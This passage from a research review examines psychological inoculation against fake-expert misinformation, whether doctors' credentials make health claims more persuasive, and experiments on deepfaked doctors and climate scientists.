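A more mundane explanation is that the American estimates were too high. Small experiments give imprecise results, and those that happen to find large effects tend to get more attention. On the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the petition's effect runs from a loss of about 2 points to a loss of about 18 in the American data, and from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 1 in the German data. A true loss of 2 to 6 points would fit both studies, so they disagree much less than "replicated" and "failed" suggest. A loss of that size still matters across a whole population, but neither experiment was large enough to show whether a lesson reduces it.

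### Choosing what to read

A group at Dartmouth College, mostly undergraduates working with the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, ran a much larger test. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues analysed the answers of 3,007 Americans, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, in a preregistered experiment. Half read the tobacco lesson, to which the team had added a paragraph about genetically modified food, and the other half read an article about Delta Airlines.

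Everyone then saw four headlines on each topic. Two cited credible experts, such as climate scientists at Stanford, making a true claim. The other two cited people with no relevant expertise, such as a farmer or "Americans with University Degrees in Science", making a false one. The lesson raised the share of people who chose a reliable headline from 63.6% to 73.4% on climate, and from 57.3% to 61.3% on modified food. Nearly all of the benefit came from avoiding the unreliable headlines, which inoculated people found less accurate and less tempting, while their view of the reliable headlines barely improved.

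The researchers also had each participant read a full misinformation article, either a version of the Oregon Petition or a similar petition against modified food. The articles made people's beliefs less accurate by 0.087 points on a four-point scale for climate and 0.115 for modified food, compared with 0.054 and 0.064 among inoculated people. The lesson may have reduced the harm by around 40%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Chun and colleagues conclude that the lesson failed to neutralise the misinformation.

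That is a fair summary of what they could show, though "failed" is a little strong. For climate, the estimated protection was 0.033 with a standard error of 0.032, so the data are compatible with anything from no protection to complete protection. Even 3,007 people, compared with 392 in Cook's experiment, were too few to settle the question, because the misinformation had so little effect.

The results did not differ between Democrats and Republicans. This is some evidence against the idea that the lesson works mainly on one side of politics, although party is only a rough measure of views about free markets.

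### Many falsehoods, and the order of events

The experiments so far exposed people to a single false message, but social media users see many. Researchers recruited 6,816 people in 12 countries and showed most of them 20 real climate disinformation posts from Twitter. Six groups first read an inoculation. Each inoculation opened with the same warning about politically motivated groups and then emphasised something different:

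- the scientific consensus
- the trustworthiness of the scientists on the UN's climate panel
- the pros and cons of climate policies
- the moral case for acting
- the habit of checking whether a claim is accurate
- positive feelings about climate action

None of them taught the fake-expert trick, though the emphasis on consensus and on trustworthy scientists covers similar ground.

Uninoculated people who read the 20 posts felt less positive about climate action than people who saw no posts, by 0.33 standard deviations, and did less work on a task that paid for tree planting. The six inoculations offered almost no protection, and any benefit to feelings or beliefs was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. The one clear exception was the accuracy inoculation, which made people somewhat better at telling true climate statements from false ones.

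More encouragingly, an exploratory analysis found that after the first post, people in five of the six inoculated groups felt more positive about climate action than uninoculated people did. The advantage had gone by the end. If that pattern is real, a short written lesson may help against one faked scientist but do little against the "synthetic chorus" that Malkoç describes.

Timing may matter as well. *Combatting Climate Disinformation* (Christner, Merz and colleagues, 2024) compared prebunking with debunking among 1,401 people in Germany. Participants saw a post claiming that more carbon dioxide emissions are good for plants because the gas is plant food. Most also saw a correction, either before or after the post, that gave the facts, exposed the faulty logic, or did both. They all then rated their agreement with the claim on a seven-point scale.

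| Correction | Shown before the post | Shown after the post |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | −0.28 (not significant) | −0.69 |
| Logic | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Both | −0.32 (not significant) | −0.73 |

The figures are changes in agreement compared with people who saw the post and no correction. Corrections worked better after the post than before it (p = 0.007). The results give only weak support for teaching people to recognise misleading techniques, although Christner and colleagues stress that the logic lesson was the only prebunk that worked. The gap between 0.45 and 0.28 is smaller than the standard error of either estimate (0.19), and a separate test found no evidence that the best type of correction depended on timing.

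The logic lesson also dealt with oversimplification, so it provides no direct evidence about fake experts. Debunking had an advantage too, because people answered the question immediately after reading the correction, whereas a forger's audience might see it days later or never.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, replaced the text with a 90-second cartoon. Its fake expert, Dr. Trusmi, has a "GhD in cashology" from the "University of Multilevel Marketing" and gives business and health advice. A narrator explains that anyone can call themselves an expert and that people misuse or invent credentials for money or political goals. Of the 1,583 British participants, some watched this video, others watched videos about conspiracy theories or polarising content, and a control group learned about freezer burn. Everyone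 then rated how manipulative a set of social media posts were.

People who watched the fake-expert video rated fake-expert posts as more manipulative than the control group did, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish these posts from honest posts on the same subjects barely changed (0.02 standard deviations). A further analysis that allowed for differences between individual posts gave a more favourable result, though it was only just significant (p = 0.045).

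Two other results suggest that the lesson mostly made people warier in general, rather than teaching them to recognise a particular trick. Viewers of the fake-expert video became more suspicious of honest posts on unrelated subjects, and the other two videos raised suspicion of fake-expert posts at least as much as the fake-expert video did.

Other recent trials had more positive results but tested different lessons. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports benefits from a game that teaches manipulation techniques. In a trial that Baydili and colleagues describe, 854 women read about five common features of misinformation before seeing false claims about breast cancer screening. The inoculation reduced the harm that the claims did to their attitudes and intentions.

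The largest campaign so far reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. Its videos taught viewers about scapegoating, quoting out of context and discrediting opponents, but did not cover fake experts. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports surveys of 19,735 people about the videos.

Trials that imitate ordinary social media use have had worse results. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, researchers gave people a lesson on emotionally manipulative language and then let them scroll through a mock feed. Across studies with 3,881 participants, they concluded that the lesson was not effective in this setting. When the lesson appeared in the feed, it did not reduce engagement with real tweets that used such language. Earlier trials had mostly asked people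 to judge posts one at a time, which already prompts them to be wary.

Protection also seems to fade. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments that followed people over time and reports that the effect of inoculation is modest and declines fairly quickly without reminders. In one experiment, up to 60% of participants had dropped out by 30 days, so the estimates of how fast the effect declines are rough.

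Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, generally find that inoculation improves people's ability to identify misinformation. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises "serious concerns" about the method of one of the most cited, and notes that an American Psychological Association consensus statement cites it. Even a sound average would not show whether teaching people to recognise fake experts works, since it would mix games, videos and texts about many different tricks. Few studies have tested the fake-expert lesson directly, and they mostly show small effects on suspicion and uncertain effects on belief.

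### When the credentials are real

The climatologist impersonated in a deepfake is a qualified expert, so by its own logic the fake-expert lesson should not protect against impersonation. It could even do harm if it leads people to trust anyone with the right credentials. The Dartmouth results are mildly reassuring. Inoculated people and other people gave the headline about Stanford climate scientists almost the same accuracy rating, with a difference of 0.006 on a four-point scale. But in that experiment credible experts made only true claims and the others made only false ones, so nobody saw a credible expert say something false, which is what a deepfake appears to show. Chun and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the truth of the claim and the legitimacy of the expert separately, which none of the experiments above did.

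There are also hints that inoculation might work partly by making people more suspicious of experts in general. One of the true headlines cited 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine who said that genetically modified food is safe. Inoculated people were less likely to click on it and rated it as slightly less accurate. The researchers suspect that readers mistook the laureates for fake experts. The readers would have been partly right, because a physics prize does not make anyone an authority on crops. The effect was small, and because there were eight tests on true headlines, it may be due to chance.

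Physicians do know something about irritated throats, so the cigarette advertisement is an odd example of missing expertise. Readers could easily conclude, more broadly than intended, that they should be wary of campaigns that prominently feature doctors. Together with the general suspicion that Biddlestone's team observed, this suggests that a fake-expert lesson might make some people doubt a forged professor, but only by making them doubt genuine professors too. That would help a forger who wants to devalue experts almost as much as being believed.

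A better-matched lesson would teach people that forgers copy real experts. At least two trials have inoculated people against deepfakes directly. In *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, a preregistered experiment with 297 people, half watched a video that warned them about deepfakes and analysed a weakened example. They then sorted 10 videos into real and fake, and outperformed the control group by 0.625 standard deviations. The reported confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.32 is probably in number of videos rather than standard deviations, which would mean about one more correct answer out of ten. That is a large effect for this field, but sorting videos on request is a different skill from doubting a video that nobody has flagged, and the abstract does not report whether people believed what the speakers said.

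Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, did measure belief. One third of their participants read about the dangers and typical features of deepfakes, one third played a game that involved identifying them, and one third did neither. Everyone then saw a political deepfake, which showed either Joe Biden supporting abortion rights or Donald Trump opposing them, according to Zhang's newspaper article *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*.

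Both the text and the game made the videos less credible and made people more willing to debunk them. Yet people who saw a deepfake that went against their own views agreed with its message more than people who saw one that matched their views. Every group saw a deepfake, so the experiment can't show how much the videos persuaded anyone. The result is still a reason to measure credibility and belief separately, since a viewer may distrust a clip and still absorb some of its message.

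Zhang's team tested only the two politicians, so their results may also not carry over to a faked scientist. People who fall for a fake Biden are mainly misled about Biden, while those who fall for a fake climatologist may be misled about the climate and about what other climatologists think.

For now, two details of the experiments above offer the most promise against faked scientists. First, Biddlestone's team ends the cartoon by reminding viewers not to rely on a single expert's credentials and to check the quality of the evidence as well. That advice applies to a forged professor as much as to Dr. Trusmi, though the video as a whole did little to improve people's discernment. Second, viewers who know how many climatologists agree can weigh a dissenting one without working out whether he is real. In the false-balance experiment, where the dissenters were scientists, people who had read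 about the 97% agreement gave estimates 16 points higher than people who had only learned about staged debates.

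## Whether a doctor's credentials make a false health claim more persuasive

Teaching people to spot fake experts is worthwhile only if credentials are persuasive, as anyone who impersonates a doctor assumes they are. Researchers have tested this assumption on social media in two ways. Some have measured how widely doctors' posts spread, and others have run experiments in which a health claim comes from either an expert or an ordinary user. The measurements of spread sometimes suggest that credentials have a large effect, but the experiments show a small average advantage that varies greatly between studies.

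### Doctors among the vaccine opponents

In *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter*, Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024) collected more than 4.2 million posts about COVID-19 vaccines from April 2021. To map accounts with loyal audiences, they linked two accounts if at least two of the same people had each retweeted both accounts at least ten times. Most of the 7,720 accounts in the resulting network fell into two large groups. The researchers read popular posts from both and found that one group mainly opposed the vaccines (2,704 accounts) and the other mainly supported them (3,443).

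They then looked for "perceived experts", people whose profiles made them look like medical or scientific authorities. A title such as "Dr", letters such as MD or PhD, or a job such as "retired nurse" was enough. The team did not check whether these claims were true, because it assumed that ordinary readers don't check either. It counted possible parodies like "Dr Evil", and would have counted a "Dr Henry Jekyll" whose profile revealed a doctorate in nineteenth-century literature, since people scrolling through a feed see the name without the description. The category therefore mixes genuine specialists with fake experts and perhaps a few invented ones.

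Among individuals with English-language profiles, 185 members of the anti-vaccine group (9.8%) and 386 members of the pro-vaccine group (17.2%) were perceived experts. Roughly three in ten of these perceived experts opposed the vaccines, although surveys of medical providers found broad support for them. Harris and colleagues warn that this mismatch may lead readers to underestimate the consensus, which could happen without any impersonation. In the anti-vaccine group, perceived experts were about as likely as other members to have linked to an unreliable website at least once (30% against 31%), but they linked to academic research much more often.

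To measure influence, the team compared each perceived expert with three other users who had similar follower counts, posting habits and account ages. An anti-vaccine expert's median post received 1.43 times as many retweets as expected from the comparison, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 1.99, or from almost no advantage to a doubling. Median likes did not clearly differ. Pro-vaccine perceived experts also had an advantage on some measures, and the two groups' advantages did not differ significantly.

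### Why retweets are not persuasion

People who retweet an anti-vaccine doctor mostly belong to a community that already opposes vaccines. They may value the doctor for confirming what they think, in which case the doctor's credentials win approval without changing anyone's mind. Harris and colleagues could not see how many people read a post, and they say they could not tell how the posts affected anyone's health decisions.

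Matching also cannot remove every difference between doctors and other users. Two accounts with equal followings may differ in how well their owners write or whether they have appeared on television, and the researchers measured neither. The network contains only accounts that already had loyal retweeters. Users without a title presumably had to be unusually engaging to attract them, which could make the advantage of a title look smaller than it is.

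The retweet advantage may not be typical. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health information* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 comparisons of how often people shared posts by experts and by nonexperts, including Harris's. Experts' posts were shared more in seven, nonexperts' posts were shared more in four, and six showed no difference. Researchers in two of the underlying studies criticized real experts' posts as badly designed, too technical or dull.

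### A small average advantage

The same review provides the main evidence on belief. Simmonds's team searched four databases three times between 2023 and 2025 and included 25 studies from 22 papers, of which 14 were experiments. To measure persuasion, they pooled 16 results from 10 of the experimental papers. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group).

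The pooled effect was g = 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.387, which barely excludes zero. At that effect size, the average person who hears a claim from an expert is more persuaded than about 58% of the people who hear it from a nonexpert, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On a seven-point scale with a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference is about a quarter of a point. Simmonds and colleagues conclude that people were "only marginally more persuaded" by experts than by nonexperts. Several of the 16 results come from the same papers, so the real uncertainty is a little greater if the analysis treated them as independent.

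The results also vary widely, and almost 95% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The true effects have an estimated variance of 0.13, or a standard deviation of about 0.36. If they follow a bell curve around the average of 0.20, the nonexpert would be more persuasive than the expert in nearly three out of ten settings.

Some of this variation arises because the experiments measured different things. According to the review's summaries, seven of the 14 experiments measured beliefs or attitudes, and the other seven measured only how credible or useful the message or its source seemed. Experts changed beliefs more than nonexperts did in five of the first seven. This suggests a stronger advantage for experts than the pooled figure does, but three of those five experiments come from Simmonds's own group and had about 100 participants each.

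Simmonds and colleagues offer three explanations for the small effect. Ordinary users may have expertise of their own, because someone who has lived with an illness knows things about it that a doctor may not. People may also distrust anyone who claims to be an expert online, where titles are easy to invent. Or they may not notice who is speaking. A stolen name would have little effect on inattentive readers, but sceptical readers might be persuaded by a doctor whose identity they could confirm.

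The team also compared individual experts, such as doctors, with institutions, such as the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They found no significant difference (p = 0.246), even though institutions should have the advantage of speaking for many experts and being well known. The result does not support the idea that a familiar name adds much to a medical title, although a comparison of a few very different experiments could easily miss a modest effect.

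### Experts who were correcting myths

The review did not require the claims to be false, and the experts in its two larger TikTok experiments were telling the truth. Those experiments tested how much a credential helps a correction. Their results apply to false claims only if viewers respond to a doctor's credential the same way whether the claim is true or false.

Barratt (2024), in *Upbeat tunes make TikTok's expert debunkers more effective*, describes an experiment by Mengyu Li and two colleagues with 873 Americans who were pregnant, breastfeeding or hoping to have a baby soon. The experimental groups watched TikTok clips claiming that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, then a clip debunking the claim. In some debunking clips a medically trained influencer presented research, and in others a layperson described being vaccinated during pregnancy. The misleading clips increased misperceptions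 and most of the debunking clips countered them, according to the abstract in *New CAMER article "Correction by distraction"*, a notice from MCRC, a University of Wisconsin research centre.

Simmonds and colleagues record the experts in this experiment as more persuasive than the laypeople, but the results also varied with the background music. Experts with fast music reduced belief in the myth most, but laypeople with slow music came second, ahead of experts with slow music. The researchers suspect that fast music distracts viewers from arguing back. The experts also cited research while the laypeople cited personal experience, so the experiment cannot show how much of the experts' advantage came from their title.

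*Debunking Mental Health Misperceptions in Short-Form Social Media Videos* (Heiss, Bode and colleagues, 2024) better isolated the effect of a doctor's title by using the same woman and message in all four debunking videos, each about 30 seconds long. The message corrected the myth that asking depressed people about suicidal thoughts makes them more likely to act on those thoughts. In two videos she introduced herself as a clinical psychologist, wore a white suit resembling a doctor's coat, and had "Dr." in her account name. In the other two she wore casual clothes in a bedroom and claimed no expertise. A control group watched her talk about astrobiology.

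The study had 956 participants, and 91% of those who saw the psychologist identified her profession correctly. Going by the published test statistics, participants rated her nearly half a standard deviation more expert than the ordinary user but about a quarter of a standard deviation less credible. All four videos reduced belief in the myth. When the researchers pooled each speaker's two videos, they found no significant difference between the psychologist and the ordinary user in how much people still believed the myth (p = 0.12 and p = 0.17 on two questions). A narrower comparison, between the videos that cited no study, favoured the psychologist on one of the questions.

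Heiss and colleagues think that viewers of such videos value authenticity, and that a bedroom suggests it better than a white suit does. In a further analysis, people who saw the speaker as an expert believed the myth less, as did people who found her credible. Viewers saw the psychologist as more expert and the ordinary user as more credible, so the two effects may have cancelled out. The team adds that a persuasive correction also provides a template for a false one. This implies that a forger might do as well with an invented patient as with an invented doctor, at least among viewers who have never seen either before.

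### When a title works against the speaker

Simmonds and colleagues found signs that credentials help when other cues agree with them and hurt when other cues conflict with them. In one experiment they review, a doctor's tweets were more persuasive than an ordinary user's when the account had many followers and less persuasive when it had few. In another, on HIV advice, a source with medical experience did better than a layperson when it directed readers to an anonymous test they could take immediately, but worse when it recommended a smartphone app that was not available.

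This is weak evidence for a general rule. The follower experiment had only 63 participants, and two of the four papers that looked for such an effect did not find it. In one, the number of likes on a post made no significant difference to the expert's advantage in either of two experiments, with 340 and 552 participants. In the other, the TikTok study by Heiss and colleagues, showing a scientific article behind the psychologist did not help her.

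If the rule holds, a faked doctor on a new account with 40 followers might do worse than an anonymous post. But forgers can supply some of the missing cues. In 2022, Twitter, now X, replaced its system of verifying notable people's identities with a tick that any user with a confirmed phone number could buy, and people used it to impersonate celebrities, companies and organisations. A forger can also post the video on a page that already has an audience.

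The claim itself can clash with the title too. Viewers expect a doctor to support vaccination, so one who opposes it may come across as brave, or as a crank. The evidence on this is contradictory:

- Harris and colleagues cite an experiment on a fictional vaccine in which doctors who opposed vaccination were especially influential, and participants passed on their messages more effectively than those of doctors who supported it.
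- In an experiment with 694 Americans that Simmonds's team reviewed, people trusted health professionals more than ordinary users on a question-and-answer site, but the advantage was larger for professionals who supported vaccines than for those who opposed them.
- Harris's team expected anti-vaccine experts to gain more from their titles than pro-vaccine experts did, because of the surprise, and found no significant difference in its main analysis.

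A fictional vaccine has no reputation, so participants had little reason to doubt a doctor who warned against it. With real vaccines, people have heard the medical consensus many times and can weigh it against the dissenter's claim. That would explain why surprise helped in the first experiment and not in the second, though the two also measured different outcomes. If so, a faked doctor would be most useful to an attacker on a new subject, such as a recently approved drug, before viewers know what most doctors think of it.

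### Strangers and recognised names

Almost every individual expert in these experiments was unknown to the audience. Many were invented experts in the sense used here, like Dr. Trusmi. For example, a psychologist might exist only on a TikTok account made for a study. In the summaries of their 14 experiments, Simmonds and colleagues mention no scientist whom participants would know by name. Li's medically trained influencers may be the closest to familiar experts, as some viewers could have seen them before.

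Simmonds's team also left celebrities and politicians out of its comparison, because fame can persuade without any expertise. The pooled effect of 0.20 therefore describes what a forger gains by adding "Dr" to a made-up name. It is of little use for estimating the gain from using the name of a doctor who has both expertise and fame, such as one whom people have watched on television for 20 years.

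Monahhova, Morozova and colleagues (2026), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms of source credibility*, found a hint that a doctor's reputation matters more than their qualifications. They showed 36 people 120 health headlines, each followed by a fictional doctor's profile and verdict of "True" or "False". The profiles gave the doctor's years of experience and average patient rating. Participants rated verdicts as more persuasive, and changed their opinions more, when the doctor was experienced or highly rated. Patient ratings affected persuasiveness significantly more than experience did, but the difference in their effects on opinion change was not significant.

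The participants were mostly women, with an average age of 20. Every verdict was accurate, so none of them saw a trusted doctor give a wrong one. Still, a star rating, like fame, reflects what other people think of a doctor, while years of experience are closer to a credential. If reputation persuades more than credentials, impersonating a doctor whom patients admire should work better than inventing one with a long CV.

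Testing that directly would take a larger experiment than most of those in the review. An experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If a doctor's title had an effect of that size and a recognised name added another 0.1, comparing a known doctor with an unknown one would take about 1,570 people in each group.

### Persuading without a borrowed name

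A forger using generative AI may not need a doctor's name, because a chatbot can quickly write a lot of persuasive material. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which 697 people judged short health posts written by humans or by GPT-3, an early language model. Participants rated false posts as true more often when GPT-3 had written them, and they struggled to tell which posts it had written. In another study the reviewers cite, researchers used a public model to produce 102 articles of disinformation about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes.

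Later models have been tested against much more skilled persuaders than anonymous tweeters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

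| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's additional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for time to research them, and had cash incentives. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a children's charity as professional canvassers.

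Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to the amount of information it could supply. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The participants were discussing policies rather than medical facts, so the results don't show how well the same methods would spread a false health claim. The AI's advantage was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, and nearly everyone knows little about most medical questions.

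These chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, far longer than a TikTok video. An impersonation is usually a short clip that viewers cannot question, with no room for the many claims that made the AI persuasive. A doctor's name may therefore matter most in short clips, where a forger has the least time to argue, and is probably unnecessary in a long conversation.

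## Deepfaked experts in two experiments, on cancer prevention and on climate change

In one experiment, a deepfaked doctor told people that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer, and researchers measured how much people believed it. In another, researchers deepfaked real climate scientists contradicting their own views and asked viewers whether the clips were genuine. Both experiments used short clips, in which a doctor's name probably matters most. But the cancer experiment used an invented doctor and the climate experiment did not measure belief, so neither shows whether faking a known scientist changes people's minds.

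### Cold water and cancer

Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, recruited 308 American Facebook users through Mechanical Turk in May 2021. They chose a nonpartisan health topic and randomly assigned each person to one of three Facebook posts. In the deepfake group, 103 people watched a 38-second video of a doctor making the claim about cold water. Another 105 people read a written post that attributed the claim to the same doctor. The control group of 100 saw a post with a BBC clip about a meteor shower. All the posts showed the same numbers of likes, comments and shares.

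Lee and Hameleers write that they wanted to test fabricated statements attributed to "existing health experts and officials", but they invented the expert in their experiment, "Dr. Sarah Jones" of the World Health Organization (WHO). A research assistant recorded the interview, and the researchers used Faceswap, an open-source program, to replace her face with that of a real doctor from a medical video on YouTube. Participants never learned the real doctor's name, so the clip relied on the WHO's reputation rather than any individual's. The researchers chose an unknown speaker because people's existing opinions of a famous one might have determined whether they believed her. They acknowledge that they may have missed the effect of faking an internationally renowned health authority.

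After seeing the post, participants rated three statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree): that cold drinks after meals can cause severe diseases like cancer, that hot water is better than cold after a meal, and that cold water causes digestive problems. Their misperception score is the average of the three ratings.

| What participants saw | People | Average misperception | Standard deviation |
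|---|---|---|---|
| Clip about a meteor shower (control group) | 100 | 2.41 | 1.54 |
| Written post quoting Dr. Jones | 105 | 2.63 | 1.61 |
| Deepfake of Dr. Jones | 103 | 3.10 | 1.91 |

The deepfake raised misperceptions by 0.69 of a point compared with the control group, or about 0.4 standard deviations (p = 0.002), and by 0.47 compared with the written post, or about 0.27 standard deviations (p = 0.048). The written post did not differ significantly from the control group (p = 0.82), although it named a WHO doctor. Every group's average was below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the typical viewer of the deepfake still disagreed with the claims, but less firmly than the control group did.

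The result against the control group is fairly solid, but the result against the written post is fragile. Lee and Hameleers adjusted their analysis for misperceptions about cancer that people held before the experiment. Without that adjustment, the difference between video and text was not significant (p = 0.122), as Baydili and colleagues also point out. The adjustment is a reasonable way to remove noise, because random assignment already made the groups comparable. The p-values are also conservative, because the researchers multiplied each one by three to correct for making three comparisons. But the 95% confidence interval for the video's advantage over text, calculated from the published averages, runs from about zero to nearly a full point. With around 100 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Confirming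 a video advantage of 0.27, which would be similar to the average advantage of an expert over an ordinary user in the trials that Simmonds's team pooled, would take a larger sample.

Two features of the procedure may have affected the scores. One of the four questions about prior beliefs asked whether drinking cold water after meals can cause cancer, so everyone, including the control group, had read the claim before the experiment began. Participants had also just finished a separate experiment in which they read false articles about vaccines. That could have tired them or made them more suspicious than ordinary Facebook users.

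### Fact-checking and people who value accuracy

Lee and Hameleers expected the deepfake to make people less willing to check the claim, because a realistic video might make them more accepting of it. They asked the two groups that saw the falsehood how willing they would be to look for more information, fact-check the statements and find evidence to debunk them. Both groups averaged 4.68 out of 7 (p = 0.98). The researchers measured these intentions but did not track whether anyone acted on them.

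Among readers of the written post, people who found cancer prevention highly relevant were much more willing to fact-check than people who found it less relevant (5.25 against 3.96). Among viewers of the deepfake, the two groups hardly differed (4.75 against 4.62). Compared with the post, the video was associated with lower willingness among concerned people and higher willingness among unconcerned ones. The paper's abstract says that deepfakes discouraged people who cared about cancer prevention from fact-checking, but the researchers did not report a separate test of the drop in that group.

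Surprisingly, the gap in misperception between the deepfake and the written post was larger among people who saw themselves as accuracy-minded. Participants rated how well statements such as "I aim to arrive at the most accurate conclusions" described them. Those with high scores had an average misperception of 2.51 after the written post and 3.41 after the deepfake, a gap of 0.90. Among those with low scores, the gap was 0.06. Lee and Hameleers suggest that some people's sense of their own accuracy is an illusion, and that a video that looks like direct evidence gives them a respectable reason to believe it.

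That may be right, since a person who says "I always verify information" is describing a self-image. But the researchers tested two personal characteristics against two outcomes, and the two significant results, both with p-values of 0.04, would not remain significant after a correction for four tests. They also measured accuracy-mindedness after people had seen the post, assuming it was a stable trait. The results are therefore weak evidence that careful people are easier to fool, and they don't show that careful people are safe.

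### What the fake face contributed

The deepfake differed from the written post in more than format. It opened with a screen that showed the false claim in writing beside a photograph of Dr. Jones, who then explained it aloud, so viewers encountered the claim at least twice. The experiment also had no group that watched the research assistant's original recording. Viewers didn't know the assistant or the doctor whose face replaced hers, so an actor in a white coat might have persuaded them just as well.

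In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison with a different message. They filmed an unknown presenter giving a seven-minute talk about viruses, then made versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. In a preregistered experiment, 365 Americans each watched one version. Viewers rated the original at 6.18 out of 7 for credibility and the fully synthetic version at 5.64, a significant difference. Credibility ratings for the versions with only a synthetic face or only a synthetic voice did not differ significantly from those for the original.

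With 2023 tools, a synthetic speaker was slightly less credible than a filmed one. If the same held for Dr. Jones, her advantage over the written post came from being on video, and the face swap may have made her less credible. An actor can play an invented doctor, and AI mainly makes that cheaper, but AI is almost the only way to impersonate a particular professor. Lee and Hameleers's experiment did not test the effect of using a real expert's identity.

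### Video against text in other experiments

Other researchers have found that video persuades a little more than text, or no more at all. David Rand, an MIT professor whose team compared political clips with written versions, told MIT News that "watching video is not much more persuasive than reading text". The team's experiment was about political persuasion in general, and the clips did not have to be fake.

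For deepfakes, the widest survey of the evidence is *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, whose search ended in April 2024. The reviewers started with 2,004 papers and kept 22 that tested how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour. Only six compared deepfakes with another format, and their results conflict:

- Two found that people rated false messages as more vivid and more credible in a deepfake than in text or in text with a photograph.
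- Two found that deepfakes were no more credible than text.
- Two, including Murphy and Flynn's, found that deepfakes were no better than text at creating false memories.

The reviewers conclude that speculation about harm has far outpaced the experiments. Only four of the 20 experimental papers tested the quality of their deepfakes by checking how credible they looked, so a null result could mean either that deepfakes don't persuade or that the researchers made a bad one. All of the studies measured effects immediately, but the reviewers worry about a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but forget why they doubted it, so a fake becomes more persuasive over time.

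The review includes neither experiment on scientific topics. Lee and Hameleers published theirs after the search ended, and the climate experiment measured recognition, which was outside the reviewers' criteria. Adding Lee and Hameleers would bring the total to seven comparisons, with a video advantage in three of them and a fragile one in the newest.

Deepfake quality may explain some of the conflict. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment in which 6% of participants falsely remembered a fabricated event after reading about it. The figure was 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a better one made with a paid service. Murphy and Flynn found no such advantage, perhaps because their clips came from several sources of varying quality. In the experiment PsyPost describes, even the better fakes had only a modest effect on political attitudes,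 and no effect for one of the two stories.

Text has done better than video when researchers have compared the two using world-famous scientists. In *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people either watched a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie telling their life story or read the same story in the first person. Readers felt significantly more absorbed in it, and that carried over into how realistic and credible they found the message. But nobody believes that Einstein has recorded a new video, whereas a fake of a living climatologist can pass for a genuine recording. The life stories also made no false claims about science.

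### Two scientists and two activists

Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, came closer to a real impersonation. They made deepfakes of four real people known for their views on climate change, two of them credentialed scientists:

| Speaker | Position | Real view | View in the deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Gallaudet | Oceanographer, former acting head of the US ocean and weather agency | Accepts climate change | Sceptical |
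| Richard Lindzen | Emeritus professor of meteorology at MIT | Sceptical | Accepts climate change |
| Greta Thunberg | Climate activist | Accepts climate change | Sceptical |
| Naomi Seibt | Activist against climate policy | Sceptical | Accepts climate change |

The researchers had eight clips of 10 to 15 seconds, one authentic and one deepfake for each speaker. Each participant saw either the real or the fake clip of each speaker, chosen at random, and the clips came in random order. Participants rated each clip "definitely fake", "probably fake", "cannot tell", "probably real" or "definitely real". The researchers did not tell them how many fakes to expect, since people don't know that in ordinary life.

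They surveyed 3,035 people from five populations. The research organisation RAND supplied nationally representative panels of 761 US adults, 740 school principals and 642 teachers. The other two groups were 805 middle school pupils from Kentucky, Maine and Missouri, and 87 students at Carnegie Mellon University, which is known for computer science.

Depending on the population, people failed to identify whether a clip was authentic in 27% to 50% of answers, including the 10% to 20% in which they said they could not tell. The Carnegie Mellon students did best, correctly identifying 80% of the deepfakes and 66% of the real clips. Adults identified 46% of the deepfakes, 11 percentage points below their score on real clips. Teachers and principals also did worse on deepfakes than on real clips, while both groups of students did better on deepfakes. Students might be better at detecting deepfakes,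 or they might be more inclined to call any video fake.

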